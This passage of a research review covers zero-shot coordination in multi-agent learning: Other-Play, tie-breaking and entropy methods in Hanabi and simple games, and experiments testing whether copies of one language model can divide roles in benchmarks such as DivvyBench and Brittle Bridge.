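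The researchers added Other-Play to a self-play method called SAD, with and without an extra training task in which agents predict whether a card is playable. For each method, they trained 12 agents with different networks and random seeds. The self-play score measures how well an agent plays with its training partner, and the cross-play score measures how well agents from separate runs play together.

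| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

SAD agents from different training runs had learned incompatible codes. One used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play greatly reduced such misunderstandings and left self-play scores almost unchanged. But card prediction alone raised cross-play scores slightly more than Other-Play alone did, so training could improve more than the arbitrary colour codes.

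Swapping colours also leaves some arbitrary conventions intact. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". The meaning is the same for every colour, so swapping colours doesn't disrupt it, but another team could just as well use colour hints to mean a different card.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The two agents came from different training set-ups, so Other-Play may not account for the whole difference.

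Agents from separate runs of the same code are only a stand-in for agents from different companies. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the code as well. They created 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, a newer test environment, and kept the 11 whose agents played well enough with their own partners. Agents from separate runs of the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. The similar scores support the usual test of pairing agents from separate runs, but one research team made all the versions and used only one game.

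### Other-Play at the narrow passage

Suppose the agents at the narrow passage have seat numbers but no shared names for "go" and "yield". The symmetries that Other-Play uses are then the identity, which changes nothing, and the swap of the two action names. Let agent 1 go with probability *p* and agent 2 with probability *q*. Their chance of taking different roles depends on the relabelling:

- **Identity.** They differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.
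- **Action swap.** Agent 2 now goes with probability 1 − *q*, so they differ with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so their average is 1/2 for every *p* and *q*. Other-Play therefore gives every pair of policies the same value, so training cannot improve on any of them. Even "agent 1 goes and agent 2 yields" scores no higher than both agents choosing by coin toss, because half the relabellings turn agent 2's "yield" into "go".

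If the agents share their action names, the designer can leave the action swap off the list of symmetries. Only the identity remains, which makes Other-Play the same as self-play, as Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expected Return Symmetries*. Self-play can find the rule "agent 1 goes and agent 2 yields", which scores 1. If another training run finds the reverse rule, agent 1 from one run would always clash with agent 2 from the other. Copies don't have this problem because they all use the policies from a single run, and they only need to know their seat numbers.

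Other-Play protects agents from partners whose arbitrary choices may differ from their own. Copies need this protection less, and it can lower their score. In the lever game, copies that share names for the levers can all pull the same 1.0 lever and score 1, but with Other-Play they would score 0.9.

The protection becomes more valuable if the copies also meet other agents. Suppose each company independently picks one of the 1.0 levers at random for all its agents to pull. If a share *s* of an agent's partners are its own copies, its expected score is *s* + (1 − *s*)/9. This is below 0.9 if more than about one partner in nine comes from another company, and the companies would then do better to have all their agents pull the 0.9 lever.

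Copies may also need Other-Play if their labels depend on viewpoint, as with the four objects on the table, because the rule "pull the 0.9 lever" leads them to choose the same lever even when their labels differ.

### When several plans are equally good

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play is the best training method the designers could agree on. Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which assumes that all the best solutions to the Other-Play objective are compatible with one another. To show when this fails, they first defined the task precisely, as the label-free coordination problem:

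1. Each designer receives a copy of the same game in which the players, actions, observations and states have new random labels.
2. Each designer uses the same training method to train a full team on their own copy of the game.
3. Each designer keeps only one agent from that team.
4. The agents from the different designers play the original game together, with their actions translated back into its labels.

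The problem is to find the training method that gives the highest expected score when all designers use it.

Renumbering the players affects the score they can expect. Suppose they play two rounds of the earlier matching game, with two unmarked levers instead of buttons, and get 1 point for a match and lose 1 for a miss. They match half the time in the first round, so they expect 0 points from it. With seat numbers, both can then pull the lever that agent 1 pulled in the first round, for an expected total of 1. Without seat numbers, they can repeat a match but have to toss coins again after a miss, so the expected total is 1/2.

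In their version of Other-Play, Treutlein and colleagues also relabel the players, so the best policies may have to be random. They therefore use a training method that can learn action probabilities as well as fixed choices.

After a match in the first round, the agents can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever:

| What the agents do after a match | Expected total |
|---|---|
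| Both repeat | 0.5 |
| Both switch | 0.5 |
| One repeats and the other switches | −0.5 |

"Repeat" and "switch" both maximize the Other-Play objective. Goyal and Janssen raised the same difficulty about precedents, where several rules fit the same history. Treutlein and colleagues found in experiments that Other-Play learned the two rules about equally often, so agents from different runs were often incompatible. They suggest that a similar problem may explain why Other-Play without card prediction scored more than eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi.

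Their remedy is a tie-breaking function that ranks the best policies without relying on labels. For instance, a function that ranks policies higher when their actions are more strongly correlated would select "repeat". In the experiments, the function was a neural network with fixed random weights that gave each policy a score. Each designer would train up to 32 policies and keep the highest-scoring one. This brought cross-play close to the best possible value.

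Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play with tie-breaking solves the label-free coordination problem, and that its expected score equals the highest value of the Other-Play objective. At the narrow passage, when the agents have no shared action names, that value is 1/2, so no training method can score higher there.

They nevertheless consider their solution unsatisfactory, because zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary agreements and the designers now have to agree on a tie-breaking function. They propose a stricter setting, in which designers may share general ideas but not random seeds, parameters or code. Copies, by contrast, share all their code and parameters, including any tie-breaking rule.

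This difference also affects how agents should use an external feature that tells them apart. In another of Treutlein and colleagues' examples, the agents play two rounds of a similar lever game, and then only agent 1 has an extra task. The task distinguishes the agents, so after a miss one can switch levers while the other stays. Both then expect a total of 2 points, compared with 1.5 if they toss coins after a miss. Treutlein and colleagues would still prefer the coin toss, because strangers have no good reason to pick one agent over the other to switch. But copies can include "the agent with the extra task switches" in their program.

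Hayler and colleagues describe a lever game in which the players see five levers under different hidden numberings. They quote an answer in which the language model Claude Opus 4.5 recognised that, after a miss, one player should follow the other, who should stay. It proposed that each player start with lever 1, then follow if the other player's lever has a higher number than their own and stay otherwise.

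This rule fails because the players don't share a numbering of the levers. If two copies use it and miss in the first round, each sees the other at a lever it numbers above 1, so each moves to the other's lever and they swap. Each then sees the other at the lever it numbers 1, so both stay and they never match. Choosing only unused levers would guarantee a match by the third round, as it does with five buttons.

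*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues that if several objects still look alike to the agents, avoiding arbitrary conventions doesn't determine which one they should choose. It therefore gives the agents information about shared attention, so that an object they are both attending to can stand out even if it has no distinctive features.

### When the symmetries are unknown

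A designer who uses Other-Play must know the game's symmetries beforehand. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) ran into this limitation in *OvercookedV2*, where agents cook together in a simulated kitchen and often only one of them can see which recipe to prepare. The symmetries depend on the kitchen's layout, so no single list of symmetries works for all layouts. The researchers had Other-Play swap the recipes' ingredients.

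Other-Play had a higher average cross-play score than self-play in all six test layouts, but its averages were low, from −11 to 62, compared with 121 to 175 when the same agents played with their own training partners.

Agents that didn't train together can fail for reasons other than incompatible conventions. In a small game by Gessler and colleagues, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses a button that lights one of many numbered bulbs. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob could always guess the animal correctly. But agents trained by self-play fail when a new partner lights a bulb they didn't see in training.

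The original Overcooked kitchen had a similar problem. Gessler and colleagues started some practice games in situations that agents from different training runs had reached together, but still trained each team separately. In one layout, this raised the average cross-play score from 59 to 140. Copies of agents that trained together are less likely to surprise one another this way.

Muglich and colleagues try to learn the relabellings instead of asking the designer to list them. They look for relabellings that turn the best self-play policies into equally good ones, even if the relabellings don't preserve every detail of the game. Each designer trains several teams by self-play, searches for relabellings that preserve the teams' scores, and uses these in Other-Play. In Hanabi, Other-Play scored 21.64 in cross-play with 11 learned relabellings and 8.61 with all 120 colour permutations.

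The results in OvercookedV2 are less impressive. The average cross-play score rose from 6.7 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between them shrank mainly because the agents did much worse with the partners they had trained with.

The method also can't resolve the tie between "repeat" and "switch" in the game with two levers and two rounds. The levers' new names apply in both rounds, so renaming never turns one rule into the other. With three levers, as with three buttons, there is only one best rule, and the method works.

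### Training with more randomness

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't use a list of symmetries. Many training methods keep agents exploring by adding a small bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities over the available actions. This method uses a much larger bonus and, after training, has the agents always take their most probable action.

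Forkel and colleagues prove that if the bonus is large enough, training ends at the same policy wherever it starts, and this policy treats all symmetric options alike. The proof assumes exact updates and a separate set of probabilities for every possible history. They originally claimed a similar result for the noisy updates used in real training, but found a mistake in that part of the proof and now present that result only as a conjecture.

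In practice, the larger bonus worked very well in two-player Hanabi. The table compares these results with those of Muglich and colleagues, whose agents had a different training set-up:

| Study | Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muglich and colleagues | Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Muglich and colleagues | Other-Play with known symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Muglich and colleagues | Other-Play with learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |
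| Forkel and colleagues | Self-play with a small entropy bonus | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Forkel and colleagues | Self-play with a larger entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The larger bonus doesn't suit every game. In another game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can switch a lamp on or off to tell Bob which it is. The team gains 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. A team that trains together can agree on a code for the lamp and score 10, but a partner with the opposite code will always guess wrong. Alice can also give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, so the team scores 7 without a code, or she can end the game and earn the team 1 point.

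With a large enough entropy bonus, agents learned to give up the 3 points to show the animal. But when showing it meant losing 8 points, they ended the game for 1 point, although showing the animal would have left them with 2. During training, the bonus keeps Bob's choices partly random, so Alice can't rely on him to use what she shows him. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

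At the narrow passage, a large entropy bonus would make copies worse off if they have seat numbers and shared action names. Swapping "go" and "yield" for both agents leaves the table of scores unchanged, so the swap is a symmetry even if both agents know the names. Forkel and colleagues' theorem therefore implies that each agent ends up going with probability 1/2. Choosing the most probable action doesn't help, because both are equally probable. The copies would get through half the time, whereas ordinary self-play could get them through every time.

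## Experiments with copies of one language model

Language models often work in teams of several copies of one model. They receive their task as a written description and usually haven't trained together for it, so they have to work out a division of roles as they go. Four studies tested how well they do this. Their results differ widely, partly because each study gave the copies different ways to tell themselves apart:

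| Study | Names | Randomness | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinishaw and colleagues | Players 1 and 2, though perhaps not in the prompt | Agents state a probability for each action | None |
| Yuan and colleagues | "Leader" and "Follower", numbers, or none | Random sampling, switched off in some tests | Up to ten steps |
| Hayler and colleagues | A different role for each player | Little, because the temperature was 0 | Earlier turns, in games with several turns |
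| Parsaee and colleagues | A number for each agent | Random sampling | All earlier steps and the agent's own notes |

The agents could not talk freely in any of these studies. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Parsaee and colleagues mention, covers communication. One of its tasks is electing a leader in a network where agents can exchange only limited messages.

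### A single round

Sinishaw and colleagues tested 13 models in games with two to ten actions. Two, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, run on their developers' servers and date from mid-2026. The other eleven are open models, which anyone can download. They have 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the oldest dates from 2023.

In each trial, two instances of one model saw the payoff table and, at the same time, gave a probability for each action. The researchers calculated the expected payoff from the two answers. The models therefore only had to state the right probabilities and didn't have to pick an action at random, which GPT-4o had done badly in the tests by Jang and colleagues.

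The researchers converted the payoffs to a scale on which 1 is the best combined result, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the symmetric equilibrium (the worst one if there are several). In the running example, these correspond to success rates of 100%, 0% and 50%. If both copies go with probability *p*, their score is

4*p*(1 − *p*) − 1 = −(2*p* − 1)²

The score is 0 if each copy has a 50% chance of going and negative if the chance is anything else. A score of −0.5 means the copies take different roles only a quarter of the time, as they would if each had an 85% chance of going.

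Several open models, including Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B, scored above 0 in matching games but below −0.5 in anti-coordination games, where they would have done much better by giving every action the same probability. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination games. A score of 0.86 would be a success rate of 93% in the running example.

Scores in Chicken are harder to interpret, because copies can score above 0 without taking different roles. With the payoffs used for the best symmetric plan, two agents that always yield would score 0.5. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.76 in Chicken, but this score may reflect caution more than an ability to divide roles, since the same model did so badly in anti-coordination games.

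Battle of the sexes also gave mixed results. In an example from Sinishaw and colleagues, both copies choose the action named A, so one gets 3 and the other gets 2, compared with 1.2 each in the mixed-strategy equilibrium. Choosing A is the same kind of rule as "go to the concert", which works because the copies share a name for the action. Gemma 4 e4B still scored −0.88, close to the worst possible result.

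The researchers also tested the open models in games with two teams of two or three agents each. In one of these games, the payoff falls as more agents use the same resource, so the agents need to spread out. With two actions, at least eight of the eleven models scored below the equilibrium, while DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored about 0.5. With three actions, even these two scored slightly below 0. The researchers didn't test the hosted models in the team games because of the cost, so we don't know whether they would have done better.

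### Did the prompts number the players?

Sinishaw and colleagues say in their method section that they queried the two instances "as Players 1 and 2". But in their discussion, they attribute the failures to the lack of any player index that could break the tie. The paper doesn't include the prompts, so readers can't tell from it which description is right.

The hosted models' high scores in anti-coordination games suggest that the prompts distinguished the players in some way. If both instances had received exactly the same prompt, their answers could still vary between trials, but they would be independent draws from the same distribution. In the running example, the two answers would then differ at most half the time on average, so the average score could not be above 0. Even with ten actions, the instances would choose the same one in at least 10% of attempts on average.

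Numbering two instances 1 and 2 would be enough to let them take different roles. So would giving them a payoff table and telling one that it chooses the row and the other that it chooses the column. Either would allow a rule such as "player 1 takes the first action and player 2 takes the second".

If the prompts gave the copies different player numbers, the open models failed at a task they could have solved. The discussion's explanation that nothing could break the tie would then be wrong for these games, and the low scores would show that the models didn't use their player numbers. If the prompts were identical, the open models still did worse than a stated coin toss, but the hosted models' results would be very hard to explain.

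Sinishaw and colleagues also ran the hosted and open models on different systems and with different numbers of trials, so they can't attribute the whole gap between the two groups to the models' abilities. Among the open models, size did not predict success.

### A name needs a rule

Yuan and colleagues varied the names directly in DivvyBench, the test in which two agents have ten steps to take eight targets. In the dividing version, the agents take a target only if exactly one of them chooses it, while in the matching version both must choose it in the same step. A mixed version has four targets of each kind. An episode succeeds only if the agents take all eight targets, which are coloured balls, areas in a survey grid or places in a home.

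Most of the tests used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model from February 2026, with its thinking mode switched off. The prompt told the agents that they reasoned in exactly the same way and differed only in their labels.

The researchers compared ordinary reasoning, in which each agent looks at the scene and takes the most useful action, with a set of instructions they call Theory of Scene. These instructions ask each agent to do the following:

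1. Decide whether the agents are working on the same targets or already have separate parts.
2. Work out whether each target needs both agents, only one agent, or several stages in turn.
3. Put the targets in an order that both agents can derive.
4. Take the first target that needs both agents, or take its own share, according to its label, of those that need only one.

The table gives the success rates in the dividing version. The results for ordinary reasoning come only from the episodes with coloured balls.

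| Reasoning and temperature | No names | A0 and A1 | Leader and Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, temperature 0 | 0% | Not reported | 0% |
| Theory of Scene, temperature 0 | 0.7% | 93% | 100% |
| Theory of Scene, temperature 0.7 | 13% | 99% | 99% |
| Theory of Scene, temperature 1 | 11% | 99% | 99% |

At temperature 0, neither the names nor the instructions helped much alone, but agents with both succeeded every time, as the theory of outside differences predicts. In the matching version, agents with the same instructions succeeded every time with or without names.

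The low success rates without names at higher temperatures are more surprising. The copies succeeded only 11% to 13% of the time, while two agents picking uniformly at random among the remaining targets would succeed about 98% of the time. This is probably because the instructions lead both copies to the same order and the same first target, and sampling rarely moves either of them away from it.

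At temperature 0, the agents wasted 24% of their steps when they were named "A0" and "A1", and 9% when they were named "Leader" and "Follower". Both pairs of names distinguish the agents equally well, but "Leader" may make it more obvious who should take the first target.

Even with role names, the agents didn't divide the targets perfectly. At temperature 0.7, the overlap between their first-step choices was 0.22 under Theory of Scene and 0.69 under ordinary reasoning. An overlap of 0 would rule out a collision. They succeeded so often partly because they could recover within ten steps.

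Yuan and colleagues compared Theory of Scene with six other methods. The table shows four of them, all with role names and a temperature of 0.7:

| Method | Divide | Match | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Choose what stands out | 47% | 42% | 50% |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions | 57% | 67% | 36% |
| Predict the partner | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 100% | 99% |

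Theory of Scene averaged 99.6% over the three versions. Predicting the partner came second with 71.1%, although most of the predictions in the dividing version were wrong. A wrong prediction can still separate the agents, because an agent that expects its partner to take the red ball will choose another one.

Seeing what the partner had done did not make the predictions more accurate. In the dividing version, the predictions were right 34% of the time on the first step and 31% on later steps. In the matching version, accuracy stayed at about 92%.

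The researchers also gave the predicting agents the instructions for reading the scene and the roles, but had them act on their predictions about each other. Their success rate rose from 73% to 89% in the dividing version and fell from 87% to 69% in the matching version. Both agents could now derive the same order of targets, but their predictions could still lead them to deviate from it.

These results are strong evidence that copies can follow a division rule, but weaker evidence that they can invent one, because Theory of Scene already gives each agent the rule of taking the share that belongs to its label and leaving the rest to the others. Yuan and colleagues designed both the method and DivvyBench, where the targets stay the same across episodes. The method also did well on two tests designed by other researchers, so it is less likely to work only on DivvyBench.

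In the tests by Parsaee and colleagues, one GPT-5.1 agent did propose such a rule without being given one. When the agents on a ring kept switching colours together, it wrote in its notes that the agent with the smallest number should switch and the others should stay. The ring had only three agents, so each could see the other two agents' numbers and knew whether its own was the smallest. On a longer ring, an agent sees only its two neighbours, and several agents may each have a smaller number than both of their neighbours.

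### Larger teams

In DivvyBench, Theory of Scene remained close to perfect in teams of up to five agents. The other methods became worse at matching as the team grew, because one agent with a different choice could spoil a step. They didn't become consistently worse at dividing, because a collision holds up only the agents involved while the others can still take targets.

Yuan and colleagues also tested up to 100 agents in GovSim, a simulation in which agents harvest from a shared resource that holds at most 100 units. In each round, every agent asks for a whole number of units without talking to the others, and whatever remains then doubles, up to the maximum. The agents can therefore take 50 units in total from a full resource without depleting it.

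Five agents can each take ten units, so they can all do the same thing. With 100 agents, an equal share is half a unit, which no agent can take. Half of the agents would have to take one unit and the other half none, so the copies need to take different roles.

Choosing independently at random would nearly solve this. If each agent took one unit with probability 1/2, the total would be between 40 and 60 in about 96% of rounds. But in the first round of one scenario, more than 20% of the agents asked for at least half of the resource under four of the methods, including ordinary reasoning and predicting the others. Under Theory of Scene, almost none did. Most of the harm therefore came from agents that misjudged their share, before it could matter which of them took a unit.

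### When the copies see or think differently

Yuan and colleagues also tested the agents with different inputs. They listed the targets in one order for the first agent and in the reverse order for the second, and warned both that their lists might differ. With ordinary reasoning, success in the dividing version rose from 41% to 95%, because each agent tended to choose from the top of its own list. In the matching version, success fell from 97% to 0%.

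The lists helped for the same reason as the four objects on the table, which looked different from each side. Such a difference doesn't help a team coordinate in general, because it also prevents the agents from matching. In the mixed version, ordinary reasoning succeeded only 5% of the time.

Theory of Scene still succeeded 99% of the time in the dividing version, 93% in the matching version and 83% in the mixed one. When both agents had the same list, they usually followed its order. When the lists differed, they often sorted the coloured balls alphabetically, which gave them a common order again. But they did this in only 62% of decisions with a reversed list and 65% with a shuffled one.

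Using two different models also helped with dividing, though less than one might expect. Yuan and colleagues paired Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with Gemma-4-26B, a model from another company. The table gives the success rates in the dividing version, with standard errors of up to about 4 percentage points:

| Method | Two Qwen agents | Two Gemma agents | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 41% | 49% | 53% |
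| Choose what stands out | 47% | 34% | 65% |
| Predict the partner | 73% | 67% | 79% |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions | 57% | 94% | 87% |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With ordinary reasoning, the mixed pair did only slightly better than two copies of Gemma, a difference within the margin of error. Different models may still pick the same target as the obvious choice. The researchers also paired the larger Qwen model with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and none of the other methods clearly improved on this pair's average over the three versions.

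Success rates for pairs of copies differed greatly between models, so a low score for one model doesn't mean that every model has the same difficulty. With ordinary reasoning, two agents running GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 93% of dividing episodes, while two running the larger Qwen model succeeded in 41%.

Copies of one model can also reason by different methods. When the first Qwen agent used ordinary reasoning and the second predicted its partner, they succeeded in 97% of dividing episodes, compared with 41% when both used ordinary reasoning and 73% when both made predictions. In the mixed pair, the first agent acts on its first idea, and the second correctly expects this and does something else, as when one of the two cars at the narrow passage stops reasoning a level before the other.

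But someone had to give the two agents different methods, which is already a way of assigning roles. The success rate also depended on which agent received which method, and was only 74% when the first agent made the predictions and the second used ordinary reasoning. The agents had different role names too, which may have changed what they expected of each other.

### Learning from earlier attempts

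In the study by Parsaee and colleagues, each agent on the ring could see all of its own and its neighbours' earlier colours. It could also write private notes, which it got back in the next step. The rings had three, five or eleven agents but only two colours, so at least one pair of neighbours always had to match. The aim was to have only one such pair.

The researchers ran each test five times for 15 steps. The table shows how close the agents were to the best possible result on average, with 0 for no improvement on the starting position and 100 for the best result throughout:

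| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 73 | 58 | 70 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Simple program that updates with probability 0.3 | 75 | 80 | 83 |
| Random choices | 69 | 54 | 50 |

The o3 agents escaped the loop by waiting to see whether their neighbours would switch first, while GPT-4.1 Nano almost never escaped. But a simple program did better than o3 on every ring. In this program, each agent tosses its own biased coin to decide whether to update its colour, so usually only some agents change at once. On the two smaller rings, o3 did only slightly better than agents that chose at random.

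o3 did better at stopping once it had found a good arrangement. It made the result worse in at most about 1% of steps, compared with 13% to 33% for random choices. This measure has to be read together with the first one, though. GPT-4.1 Nano was exactly as stable as o3 on the ring of three, because agents that all switch together never increase their number of conflicts.

In a smaller set of tests on the ring of three, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all reached the best result within 20 steps. These results, which Parsaee and colleagues call preliminary, suggest that several models from 2025 could break such loops. The agents had reasoning, agent numbers and random sampling all at once, so the tests don't separate their effects.

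Hayler and colleagues studied repeated attempts in two games that resemble the running example. In Narrow Tunnel, two agents start at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and have to swap places. The middle tile holds only one agent, and if both try to enter it, neither moves. Each turn before they finish subtracts 1 point from the score. The best policies score −5.

In Brittle Bridge, both agents start on the same side of a bridge five tiles long. The bridge collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. The penalty for a collapse is 1,000 points. One agent therefore has to cross while the other waits or steps back.

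The researchers ran each game 50 times with two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, which its developer has since withdrawn, and 50 times with two copies of GPT-5.2. They counted a score of −20 or lower as a failure.

| Game | Model | Average score | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow Tunnel | Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.6 | 0% |
| Narrow Tunnel | GPT-5.2 | −8.9 | 2% |
| Brittle Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.7 | 14% |
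| Brittle Bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.0 | 10% |

The agents almost always got through the tunnel, although GPT-5.2 took about four more turns than necessary. The tunnel is a much easier problem than a single round of the running example, because the agents have different roles and start at different ends, and if they block each other, they lose a turn and can try again.

On the bridge, the copies start in the same place, and a clash can end the game. One collapse in 50 games lowers the average by about 20 points, so GPT-5.2's average shows that its bridge never collapsed, and its failures must have come from taking too long. Grok's average is consistent with about seven collapses, which would account for all of its failures.

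The same researchers had copies play ten rounds of the lever game with five levers and different hidden numberings. Grok 4.1 Fast matched in 6.1 rounds on average and GPT-5.2 in 7.2. The fastest rule for five unmarked buttons would give about 8.7 matches, even if the players had no names. With names, the rule "after a miss, agent 1 stays and agent 2 follows" would give 9.2. The models made some use of their history but missed simple rules that would have worked better.

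In all of these games, the agents can respond to earlier turns. Sinishaw and colleagues designed a single-round test to prevent this. They contrast their test with repeated games such as those in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), where models can adapt to earlier rounds.

### One program or two from the same model

Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write a single program for both players before the game. Such a program can give the players different roles, for example with a line that sends player 0 through the tunnel first.

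The researchers had each model write six programs. They tested each program with itself, with another program by the same model, and with programs by other models. The table gives the average scores in Narrow Tunnel:

| Model | Both players from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −5.0 | −5.0 | −17.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.2 | −5.2 | −17.1 |
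| GPT-5.2 | −5.3 | −5.7 | −13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −5.0 | −68.3 | −34.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −36.8 | −36.8 | −26.9 |

Each program Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked perfectly when both players used it, but two of the three pairings of separately written programs failed. The model had apparently chosen different conventions on different occasions. Three pairings are enough to show that this can happen but too few to estimate how often.

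An operator who wants to use copies should have the model write one program and give that program to both agents. If the operator asks the model twice, the two programs may follow different rules. For example, two copies making independent random draws might produce one program that uses "lower number first" and another that uses "higher number first".

### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

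A model that always chooses the same convention can rely on it when playing with a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues tested whether models do this in the game where Alice can use a lamp to tell Bob whether she sees a cat or a dog. In their version, the team earns 10 points for a correct guess but loses 5 for showing Bob the animal.

Strangers should choose the safe 5 points because they have no shared code for the lamp. Copies of one model could score 10 if the model always used the same code. Gemini 3 Pro did this even without being told about its partner. As Alice, it consistently turned the lamp on for a cat, and as Bob, it interpreted the signal correctly.

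Other models did worse when the researchers told them that they were playing with an identical instance. GPT-5.2 showed Bob the animal in about 5% of attempts, down from about 75%. In the other attempts, it turned the lamp on for both animals, so Bob couldn't use the lamp to tell which animal it was. When the animal was a dog, two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed it about 50% of the time, down from more than 95%.

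The information was correct and could have helped, but the models seem to have assumed that an obvious code existed without working out a code they would also follow as Bob. The researchers didn't repeat this test in Narrow Tunnel or Brittle Bridge, so it isn't direct evidence about copies that have to take different roles.

More reasoning had mixed effects in the lamp game. When Hayler and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to high, Claude Opus 5 went from never showing the animal to showing it 74% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate rose only from 6% to 11%. The average score of the smaller GPT-5 mini fell from 3.2 points to 0.9, because it more often invented a convention that its partner didn't share.

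### Instructions that help and instructions that get in the way

Hayler and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes by instructing agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. They told the agents to avoid actions that depend on a signalling code they could replace with an equivalent one or, when the players are symmetric, on an assignment of roles that could be flipped. The idea is close to Other-Play, but the agents apply it by reasoning instead of training.

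The instruction worked very well in the lamp game, where both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 chose the safe 5 points every time. But any division of roles between symmetric agents can be reversed. "Alice crosses first" is no better than "Bob crosses first", so an agent that follows the instruction strictly has to reject both.

This is roughly what happened to Grok on the bridge. Its average score improved from −149.7 to −15.9, but its failure rate rose from 14% to 30%. The new average is too high to include even one collapse, so these failures came from delay. Hayler and colleagues describe agents that each waited for the other to step onto the bridge. The instruction replaced collapses with stand-offs, which is an improvement, but agents in a stand-off still fail to cross.

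The instruction also discouraged agents from building a convention during play. Without it, Grok averaged 95.8 points in a ten-round version of the lamp game and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both took the safe option in every round and scored 50.

Yuan and colleagues included the same instruction in DivvyBench and argue that agents using it never commit to a choice. Their results are more complicated than this. The table compares it with ordinary reasoning for four models:

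| Model | Divide, ordinary | Divide, with the instruction | Match, ordinary | Match, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41% | 57% | 97% | 67% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 49% | 94% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93% | 87% | 83% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45% | 82% | 71% | 39% |

All four models became worse at matching, but three became better at dividing. If the agents had just refused to choose, they would have failed at both. Perhaps the instruction made them less likely to pick the obvious first target, so their choices spread out more. This would help with dividing and hurt matching, just as more randomness does. The main Qwen model's measured overlap on the first step fell from 0.69 to 0.52, which fits this explanation.

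Hayler and colleagues then had a language model search for a better instruction. The instruction it found asks agents to prefer actions that would still be reasonable if the partner interpreted the situation in several plausible ways, but doesn't forbid flippable roles. Grok 4.1 Fast did better across the games with this instruction than with the handwritten one, although the search had used programs written by Grok and two of those games.

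An operator running copies of one model can write the division of roles into the prompt, including which label takes which role. The agents then don't have to judge whether a convention is arbitrary, because they all have the same one.

On the ring of three, o3-mini had never escaped from the loop. Parsaee and colleagues gave it the notes that o3 had written in a successful run, which included rules about waiting and keeping track of past choices. The o3-mini agents then escaped in two of three trials, so they could follow a strategy that they hadn't found themselves.
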